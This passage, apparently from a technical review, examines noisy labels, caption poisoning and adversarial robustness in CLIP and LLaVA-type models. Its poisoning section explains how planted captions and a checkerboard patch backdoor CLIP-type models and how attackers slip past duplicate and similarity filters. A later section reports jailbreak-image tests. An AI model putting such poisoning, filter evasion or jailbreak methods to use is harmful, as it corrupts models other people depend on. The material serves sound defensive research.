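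### Fine-tuning on a small noisy set

The theorem is more relevant when someone fine-tunes CLIP on a small dataset with class labels. The set of answers is then fixed, and training can make enough passes over the data for the model to fit every wrong label. Whether it does depends on which weights fine-tuning updates.

In *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP on 16 images per class after replacing up to half the labels with random ones from other classes. In prompt tuning, all classes shared 16 learned vectors, while the class names and both encoders stayed fixed. The table compares prompt tuning with methods that can change each class separately, on one dataset of pet breeds and one of food.

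| What training could change | Pets, correct labels | Pets, half wrong | Food, correct labels | Food, half wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt vectors | 87.9% | 73.1% | 77.0% | 64.3% |
| Class-name vectors | 85.0% | 53.2% | 72.1% | 41.7% |
| Whole text encoder | 84.4% | 41.2% | 71.3% | 34.7% |
| Linear classifier | 81.5% | 44.2% | 69.4% | 34.4% |

All four methods started from what CLIP had learned about the classes. Prompt tuning kept more of that knowledge because changing the shared vectors affects every class, so it is hard to fit one beagle photo mislabelled "pug" without making other predictions wrong. Most of this protection against wrong labels disappeared when training could change the class names.

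A different loss helps further. With p as the probability of the recorded label, Wu and colleagues replace −log p with

$$\frac{1-p^{q}}{q}$$

and set q to 0.7. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's influence on the weights by p^0.7. A label that the model considers 90% likely keeps about 93% of its influence, while one it considers 1% likely keeps only 4%. *NLPrompt* (2024) follows a similar approach, combining a noise-resistant loss with a step that uses CLIP's own matching of images and texts to separate clean examples from noisy ones.

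Prompt tuning is less effective when the label errors come from another model. Li and colleagues found that when a weaker classifier supplied the labels, both prompt tuning and linear classifiers often reproduced its errors and ended up close to its accuracy. Such errors are partly systematic, so the training data can consistently support a wrong answer, and sharing the vectors between classes doesn't prevent the model from learning it.

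These experiments measure accuracy on ordinary images, and prompt tuning leaves the image encoder as easy to attack as before. The theorem fits best when the whole image encoder is trained for many passes on thousands of images, some of them mislabelled. A model can easily fit every label in a set with 16 images per class, but such a set probably has too few mislabelled images for most test photos to be near one. An experiment on CLIP would need to vary the share of wrong labels, check that each model had fitted them, and attack each model directly.

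### False captions planted by an attacker

Anyone can add to a web collection by posting a picture with some text, so an attacker can choose which captions are wrong. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested two such attacks on CLIP-type models. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one chosen photo, while a backdoor attack makes it misclassify any photo with a particular patch on it.

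To make the model call a certain beagle photo "basketball", the attacker posts copies of it with several different captions about basketball. If there were only one caption, the model could fit the false pair by moving that caption's vector and leaving the photo's almost unchanged, so the attacker uses many, which makes moving the photo's vector the simpler way to fit them. For a backdoor, the attacker puts the same small checkerboard on many different photos and gives them all basketball captions, so that the checkerboard is the only thing in the pictures that reliably predicts the captions.

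| Attack | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen photo | 3 million | 3 | 40% |
| One chosen photo | 15 million | 15 | 20% |
| Any photo with the patch | 3 million | 300 | 50% |

The rates are approximate because each comes from 32 trained models, and the margin of error for the first row is about 17 points. Clean accuracy didn't fall significantly, so an ordinary test would not reveal the attack. The patch measured 16 × 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image, but even a 4 × 4 patch had some effect.

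Caption errors are more useful to an attacker who chooses them than when they occur at random. Chen and colleagues swapped 5% of the captions in YFCC-15M at random, about 750,000, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points. Carlini and Terzis added 15 false pairs to the same collection and had roughly a one-in-five chance of controlling the model's answer for a photo of their choice.

Larger datasets don't clearly dilute a backdoor. With 300 poisoned pairs, its strength stayed about the same as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, but with 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened once the dataset passed a million. Larger models were easier to backdoor: a network with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time. Nobody can safely extrapolate from these tests to datasets of hundreds of millions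 of pairs. If the share of poisoned images required stayed at 0.01%, a backdoor in CLIP's training data would take 40,000 images, but if the number required stayed constant, a few hundred would be enough.

The results also show that a CLIP-type model can fit a few false captions among millions after only 30 passes through the data. This is some evidence for the interpolation argument at a larger scale. However, the attacker repeats the same photo or patch with related captions, and accidental errors rarely reinforce each other this way.

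Nobody can check millions of pairs by hand, so the obvious defence is to filter them automatically. The usual filters remove duplicates and obvious mismatches, but they aren't designed to stop an attacker. Carlini and Terzis note that an attacker can evade a search for exact duplicates by making tiny random changes to each copy of an image. Some collections, including LAION-400M, keep a pair only if an existing CLIP model scores the image and caption as similar. This might remove a beagle photo with a basketball caption, but the attacker can first alter the photo to match the caption, as Zhao and colleagues did with ImageNet photos.

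A better filter might examine the model's vectors. In a backdoored model, two unrelated photos with the patch had a typical cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.1 for ordinary pairs. A tight cluster of unrelated images could therefore reveal a backdoor, though a defender who doesn't know the patch would have to find the cluster among millions of images. Poisoning that targets a single photo creates no such cluster. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) also calls for defences that examine vectors as well as labels. It describes later attacks that optimise the trigger for its effect on the vectors, so a defence that detects a plain checkerboard may miss a newer trigger.

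### Instruction data written by models

Developers add another kind of weak supervision when they train LVLMs to follow instructions about images. A language model often writes the questions and answers, as it did for LLaVA. Training on such data introduces factual errors and may weaken the safety training of the LVLM's underlying language model.

The training loss raises the probability of each word in the supplied answers. If nearly all the examples are helpful answers to harmless questions, nothing in the loss preserves the refusals that the language model learned earlier. Training can then make refusals less likely, even though no example is harmful. Human-written answers without refusals could have the same effect, so the content of the data may matter more than whether a model wrote it.

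Existing jailbreak tests are consistent with this but don't isolate it from other causes. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, LLaVA-1.6 complied with most harmful requests even without an attack, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B complied with few. But the two models also differ in their language models and in how much safety training they received. A clean test would measure refusals in one language model before and after visual instruction training, then repeat the training with some refusals mixed into the data.

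## Do more or better captions improve adversarial training?

Adversarial training on web-scale image-text data produces much more robust encoders than adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, with a smaller loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The captions' share of this gain is unclear because these encoders also train on far more images. Replacing class labels with detailed captions for the same images gives a smaller improvement, which nearly disappears on a larger CLIP model.

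### Adversarial pre-training

In adversarial pre-training, the trainer attacks images throughout CLIP-style training instead of adding robustness to a finished model. The attacker alters each image to raise the contrastive loss, and the image encoder learns to match the altered image with its caption anyway. For image i, the image half of the loss rises fastest when the image's vector moves in the direction

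$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_j p_j v_j - v_i\Big)$$

where v_i is the vector of the image's own caption and p_j is the probability the model gives to caption j in the batch. (This ignores the rescaling of the image's vector to length 1.) The attack therefore moves the image away from its own caption and towards the other captions that already fit it best. If the caption of the beagle photo is "Asleep on the sofa again", the attack mainly tries to hide the sofa, and the model gets little practice at recognising a dog under attack.

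Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, adversarially trained an encoder called ΔCLIP on DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion image-text pairs. They mixed the original web captions with model-written ones in equal parts. They first trained the text encoder on unaltered data, then froze it while training the image encoder on attacked images.

Training had three stages:

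| Stage | Image size | Attack | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 steps, 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 steps, 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 steps, 8/255 | 128 million |

The total is roughly 2,000 times the number of attacked images that FARE trains on in two passes through ImageNet. Small images make this feasible because the encoder cuts a 112 × 112 image into only 64 patches, compared with 576 for a 336 × 336 image. Training on all the images at the largest size with four attack steps would have taken about nine times as much computation, counting one pass through the network for each attack step and one for the update. The run still occupied a large cluster of Google's TPU chips (a v4-512 pod) for about a week, whereas adversarial fine-tuning of a small CLIP model takes a few hours on two consumer graphics cards.

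The table compares ΔCLIP with encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet at 4/255. The last two columns show averages over nine other datasets, including cars, flowers, pets, textures and satellite images. The attack is two 100-step APGD runs.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Nine others, clean | Nine others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 72.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
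| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

On the nine other datasets, ΔCLIP is as accurate as ordinary CLIP on clean images and more than twice as robust as FARE. The largest gain is on Stanford Cars, where accuracy under attack rises from 12.7% with FARE to 88.0% with ΔCLIP. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on ImageNet causes overfitting because its images lack variety, which is consistent with FARE's large drops in accuracy on unfamiliar images.

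They also say that the added robustness reduces clean accuracy little or not at all, but their comparison can't establish this because ΔCLIP uses a larger network than the other models (ViT-H/14 instead of ViT-L/14) and different training data. OpenCLIP, an ordinary model trained on LAION-400M, scores 89.6% on clean car photos, compared with 77.9% for the original CLIP of the same size, so the choice of web data alone can change clean accuracy by more than ten points. An ordinary ViT-H/14 trained on the same captions as ΔCLIP might well be more accurate on clean images.

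Even with web-scale training, ΔCLIP does poorly on some datasets. On EuroSAT's satellite images, it scores 37.8% without an attack, against about 62% for CLIP and OpenCLIP, and only 5.0% under attack, against 11.1% for FARE. Under distribution shift, it does better than CLIP on sketches (68.3% against 61.0%) but worse on ObjectNet's photos of household objects (63.3% against 71.7%).

Developers who can't afford to pre-train a model could use web captions for adversarial fine-tuning. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that adversarial fine-tuning should continue CLIP's original task of matching noisy web images to their texts. The paper describes this method as simpler and more effective than the usual fine-tuning on labelled classes.

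### Web-trained encoders in LLaVA

Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with robust image encoders from AdvXL, which Zeyu Wang, Cihang Xie and others published in 2024. AdvXL trains an image encoder on attacked web images and their captions, using CLIP's frozen text encoder, and then adversarially fine-tunes it on ImageNet's class labels. Malik and colleagues also tested versions without the ImageNet step, called AdvXLCLIP. One of these, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as LLaVA's CLIP encoder.

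LLaVA's projection layer and language model were trained in the usual way with each encoder. The table gives average scores for two captioning and four question-answering datasets. The attacked scores were measured under the staged ensemble attack at 8/255.

| Encoder | Adversarial training data | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
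| CLIP | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet with labels | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| FARE | ImageNet without labels | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-H | Web captions, then ImageNet labels | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

AdvXLCLIP-L scored three times as high as FARE on captioning under attack and also did better on clean images. The two encoders are the same size, so size can't explain the difference. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H raised the captioning score under attack only slightly, to 44.2.

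Comparing AdvXL-H with AdvXLCLIP-H gives the clearest evidence about supervision, because they differ mainly in the extra fine-tuning on ImageNet class labels. That step lowered LLaVA's average captioning score from 100.0 to 82.9 on clean images and from 44.2 to 32.9 under attack. On TextVQA, whose questions are about text in photos, clean accuracy fell by half, from 42.3% to 21.0%. ImageNet's labels name objects, so training on them does not reward an encoder for keeping the details needed for reading.

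LLaVA also hallucinates fewer objects with a web-trained encoder than with FARE. On POPE, its F1 score was 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L, 77.1 with FARE and 86.4 with ordinary CLIP. In a transfer test on 100 photos altered by up to 16/255 to mislead other encoders, LLaVA named the main object 10 to 12 percentage points more often with AdvXLCLIP encoders than with the closest robust alternative. This lead is uncertain because the difference is only 10 to 12 photos.

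Adversarially trained encoders can be more sensitive than CLIP to natural image damage. Malik and colleagues measured how much LLaVA's COCO caption score fell as they increased a corruption from its lowest to its highest level. Under simulated fog, the score fell by 14% with CLIP, 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84% with FARE. Under reduced contrast, it fell by 31% with CLIP and by about 95% with either robust encoder. Adversarially trained encoders probably rely on strong, high-contrast shapes, which fog and low contrast weaken. However, AdvXLCLIP-L held up better than CLIP against JPEG compression and slightly better against random noise.

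### Is it the captions or the amount of data?

Malik and colleagues conclude that multimodal adversarial pre-training is the critical factor in these results, and that scale without text is not enough. Their evidence that scale is not enough is the ViT-B/16 encoder, which learned from images and class labels alone. But that encoder is also smaller than the AdvXL encoders and trained only on ImageNet, so its poor results could come from its size, its smaller training set or its lack of captions.

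They also ran a test that includes other image-only networks. To see whether a robust encoder φ_r preserves the kind of information CLIP does, they trained a matrix W to bring its output close to that of CLIP's encoder φ_c, minimising

$$1-\cos\big(\phi_c(x),\,W\phi_r(x)\big)$$

The converted vectors can then be compared with class names, as in ordinary zero-shot classification. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, AdvXL's encoders kept much more accuracy than four networks adversarially trained on ImageNet alone.

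One of the four, ConvNeXt-L, is much larger than ViT-B/16, so small network size is not the whole explanation. But ConvNeXt-L was still trained on about a million images, while AdvXL used web-scale data. The test may also favour AdvXL, which had already learned to match images to CLIP's text vectors. The test is useful for choosing an encoder before committing the computation to train a whole LVLM, but it can't show why some encoders do better.

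The comparison with FARE leaves the same uncertainty. Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's weaker results to its requirement that vectors stay close to CLIP's, but FARE was also trained only on ImageNet photos. Its objective needs no labels or captions, so a developer could use it on a billion web images. A FARE encoder trained on AdvXL's images would show how much the captions add.

Results from other kinds of training give some reason to think that the images improve robustness. Fang and colleagues found that CLIP's robustness to distribution shift comes from varied training images rather than captions, and pseudo-labelled web photos made image classifiers more robust without any captions. Captions may still matter more for an LVLM than for these models, because it has to describe colours, actions and writing as well as name objects.

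### Adversarial instruction tuning

A developer can also use adversarial instruction tuning, which means attacking images while teaching LLaVA to answer questions about them. Malik and colleagues attacked the images with three-step PGD at 4/255. They updated the projection layer and the language model but kept the image encoder frozen.

This failed badly with the ordinary CLIP encoder. The average captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Robustness also got worse. Under the weaker single attack at 8/255, question-answering accuracy dropped from 12.5% to 5.9%, while scores under the ensemble attack were close to zero both before and after. Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial instruction tuning with an ordinary encoder and got what they call a "completely crashed model".

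A likely reason is that attacks distort the encoder's output so much that the language model can't recover the right answer from it. Training would then teach the model to guess from the question and rely less on the image, which would also hurt its performance on clean images. With a robust encoder, the features of attacked and clean images stay similar (average cosine similarity about 0.95, compared with 0.53 for ordinary CLIP), so the language model can still learn from them.

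Adversarial instruction tuning starting from AdvXLCLIP-L raised question-answering accuracy under the ensemble attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and the captioning score from 41.6 to 43.5. On clean images, accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4% and the captioning score from 96.1 to 92.1. The captioning gain under attack is small and might not recur in a second training run. Also attacking images during LLaVA's first training stage brought almost no further benefit.

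Wang and colleagues got larger gains with ΔCLIP. These are averages over two captioning and two question-answering datasets:

| LLaVA version | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.9 | 54.3% | 0% |
| FARE | 84.7 | 23.4 | 46.3% | 12.5% |
| ΔCLIP | 100.1 | 60.5 | 58.8% | 29.4% |
| ΔCLIP, tuned on attacks at 4/255 | 97.3 | 63.5 | 58.6% | 31.7% |
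| ΔCLIP, tuned on attacks at 8/255 | 87.3 | 63.2 | 53.9% | 37.5% |

Most of the robustness comes from the encoder. Tuning at 4/255 adds two or three points with little downside. Tuning at 8/255 adds eight points on question answering but lowers the clean captioning score by almost 13 points, and it produces no better captions under attack than tuning at 4/255.

The stronger tuning helped more against targeted attacks. Wang and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, using ten photos for each and perturbations of up to 16/255. The attack succeeded in 65% of attempts with FARE, 20% after tuning at 4/255 and 3.3% (two of 60) after tuning at 8/255. They caution that a model can resist such attacks by ignoring the picture. For example, LLaVA resisted better with TeCoA's encoder than with FARE's. But with TeCoA's encoder, its descriptions of photos attacked at 4/255 scored only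 65, compared with 121 with ΔCLIP and no adversarial tuning.

Some of the images used to attack the tuned models at 16/255 appeared to contain parts of the target sentence as visible writing. The optimisation may produce writing that the model can read when faint pixel changes no longer work. Wang and colleagues suggest also training on images with misleading text, but they have not tested this.

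The two groups disagree about whether to update the image encoder during this tuning. When Malik and colleagues updated it, the captioning score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang and colleagues updated theirs at a twentieth of the normal learning rate and still gained robustness. The lower rate may have protected what the encoder had learned in pre-training, though neither group compared different rates.

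### Jailbreak images

Malik and colleagues also tested whether robust encoders resist jailbreak images. They used Qi and colleagues' method with about 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, and counted the toxic answers with a classifier. None of the models was trained against jailbreaks. The table gives the counts at three budgets.

| LLaVA version | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
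| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, FARE achieves most of the best model's improvement over ordinary CLIP. Web-scale training has a clear advantage only at the largest budget, where FARE produced more toxic answers than CLIP. An attacker could realistically use that budget, because a jailbreak image doesn't need to look normal.

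The counts don't show how many toxic answers each model gives with an unaltered image, and some of the 196 probably have nothing to do with the attack. CLIP's count fell when the budget rose from 16/255 to 64/255, which shows that the attack missed some adversarial examples. A better attack might narrow the gaps between the models. The classifier may also miss harmful answers that are politely worded.

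### Labels, captions or no text

Web-scale experiments change the images and the captions together. Waseda and colleagues kept the images the same and changed only how text guides adversarial fine-tuning. They had a vision-language model describe every ImageNet photo in up to 50 words, about as many as CLIP's text encoder can take in. Their method, QT-AFT, adds these captions to FARE's loss:

$$\|u_\theta(x+\delta)-u_0(x)\|^2+\lambda L_{\text{image}}$$

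Here L_image is the image half of CLIP's contrastive loss, computed on the attacked image, and λ is 10. The attacker tries to raise both terms, and training lowers them.

To see what each kind of attack damages, they attacked 10,000 ImageNet photos and measured how similar each attacked photo was to the original, its class label and its caption. The numbers are average cosine similarities in CLIP's vector space.

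| What the attack moves away from | Original photo | Class label | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Label (TeCoA) | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Original photo (FARE) | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Caption | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Photo and label | 0.404 | 0.099 | 0.155 |
| Photo and caption (QT-AFT) | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

An attack on the label "beagle" mainly makes the dog harder to recognise, while an attack on the caption "A brown and white dog lies on a sofa beside a red cushion" has to disturb the dog, the sofa and the colours. Waseda and colleagues argue that training against the caption attack therefore protects more of the image's content. Measuring the attacks' effects doesn't prove this, because each attack naturally does well on the quantity it was designed to lower. Robust accuracy after training is better evidence.

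They fine-tuned the mid-sized CLIP model ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and tested it with AutoAttack at the same budget. The averages cover 16 other datasets. One of them is PCAM, where always giving the same answer scores about 50%, so the table also gives the average without it.

| Training objective | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, without PCAM | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
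| Labels only (TeCoA) | 43.3% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| No text (FARE) | 50.3% | 22.4% | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| FARE with labels | 49.7% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 26.9% |
| FARE with captions (QT-AFT) | 51.6% | 25.8% | 24.6% | 19.6% |

Without PCAM, captions add about four points of robust accuracy to FARE and labels add one and a half. On ImageNet, labels help more than captions because they train the model on exactly the classes in the test. A developer who knows the classes in advance may therefore do better with labels.

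Replacing labels with captions changes the loss as well as the text. The label loss compares each image with the same 1,000 class names, while the caption loss compares it with the 128 captions in its batch, which differ every time. Some of the improvement could come from that variety rather than from the captions' wording. Using the caption loss with sentences that contain only each image's class name would separate the two effects.

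The gain in robustness was much smaller on the larger ViT-L/14. Over 12 datasets, QT-AFT averaged 24.7% under attack and FARE 25.5%. Excluding PCAM, QT-AFT averaged 24.3% and FARE 23.5%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Clean accuracy improved from 54.5% to 57.2%. Captions may help a larger model less because its original vectors, which FARE preserves, already contain more of what the captions describe.

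### Which parts of a caption matter

Waseda and colleagues then repeated the training on ViT-B/16 with altered captions and with captions from a smaller model.

| Text used in training | Attacked, 16 datasets | Attacked, without PCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Full captions | 25.8% | 24.6% |
| Nouns only | 25.6% | 24.1% |
| No function words ("on", "the") | 24.9% | 24.0% |
| Captions from a smaller model | 24.7% | 23.1% |
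| Words in random order | 24.0% | 23.0% |
| No adjectives or adverbs | 24.3% | 22.8% |
| No nouns | 23.2% | 22.8% |
| Class labels | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| No text (FARE) | 22.4% | 20.7% |

Every change lowered robust accuracy, but most of the benefit remained. Even captions with no nouns, and so without names for the objects in the image, did about as well as class labels. Nouns alone did almost as well as full captions, but removing only the adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy more. This is odd because the nouns-only captions have no adjectives or adverbs either. Chance differences between training runs may explain it.

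Some of the tests also appear to be smaller than the paper states. It reports 1,000 test images per dataset, but every accuracy for these models on DTD, a dataset of textures, matches a whole number of correct answers out of 96. The paper highlights that removing nouns raised robust accuracy on DTD from 14.6% to 20.8%, and suggests that adjectives matter more for recognising textures. If there were 96 images, correct answers rose from 14 to 20, which is weak evidence.

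The smaller captioning model wrote shorter descriptions, so its weaker result fits the idea that detail helps. Captions from both models had equal CLIP similarity to their photos. Filtering web data for pairs with high CLIP similarity may therefore not favour the captions that are most useful for adversarial training.

### Wrong captions

A wrong caption may do more damage than a short or scrambled one, which still describes the right photo, because a wrong caption affects both the attack and the update that follows. Suppose a photo of a beagle is mistakenly captioned "a teapot on a table". Its cosine is 0.10 with that caption and 0.30 with "a beagle asleep". With CLIP's scaling factor of 100, the model gives the beagle caption almost all of the probability. The sum in the formula for the attack's direction is then nearly equal to the beagle caption's vector, so the attack makes the photo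 look more like a beagle. Training then pulls this easy image towards "teapot", which does not teach the model to resist an attack that makes the photo look less like a beagle. Similarly, image classifiers became less robust when only the attack used wrong labels.

FARE's term would limit the damage in QT-AFT because it holds the vector near the original, whatever the caption. ΔCLIP's loss has no such term, so its protection has to come from the other captions in the collection. A model generated half of the collection's captions from the images themselves, and these probably contain fewer complete mismatches than web text. Wang and colleagues included them to provide richer language, but their main comparison has no model trained on web captions alone, so the benefit of the mixture is unknown.

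Neither Wang and colleagues' main comparison nor Waseda and colleagues' caption tests vary the share of wrong captions. To test its effect directly, researchers could follow the design Chen and colleagues used for ordinary pre-training. They would swap 0% to 30% of the captions between randomly chosen photos, adversarially train the same encoder on each version, and attack every trained model directly. A second series could test systematic mistakes by replacing "beagle" with "basset hound" in a share of the captions. Repeating the runs with FARE's loss, which ignores captions, would show how much robustness the images provide by themselves.
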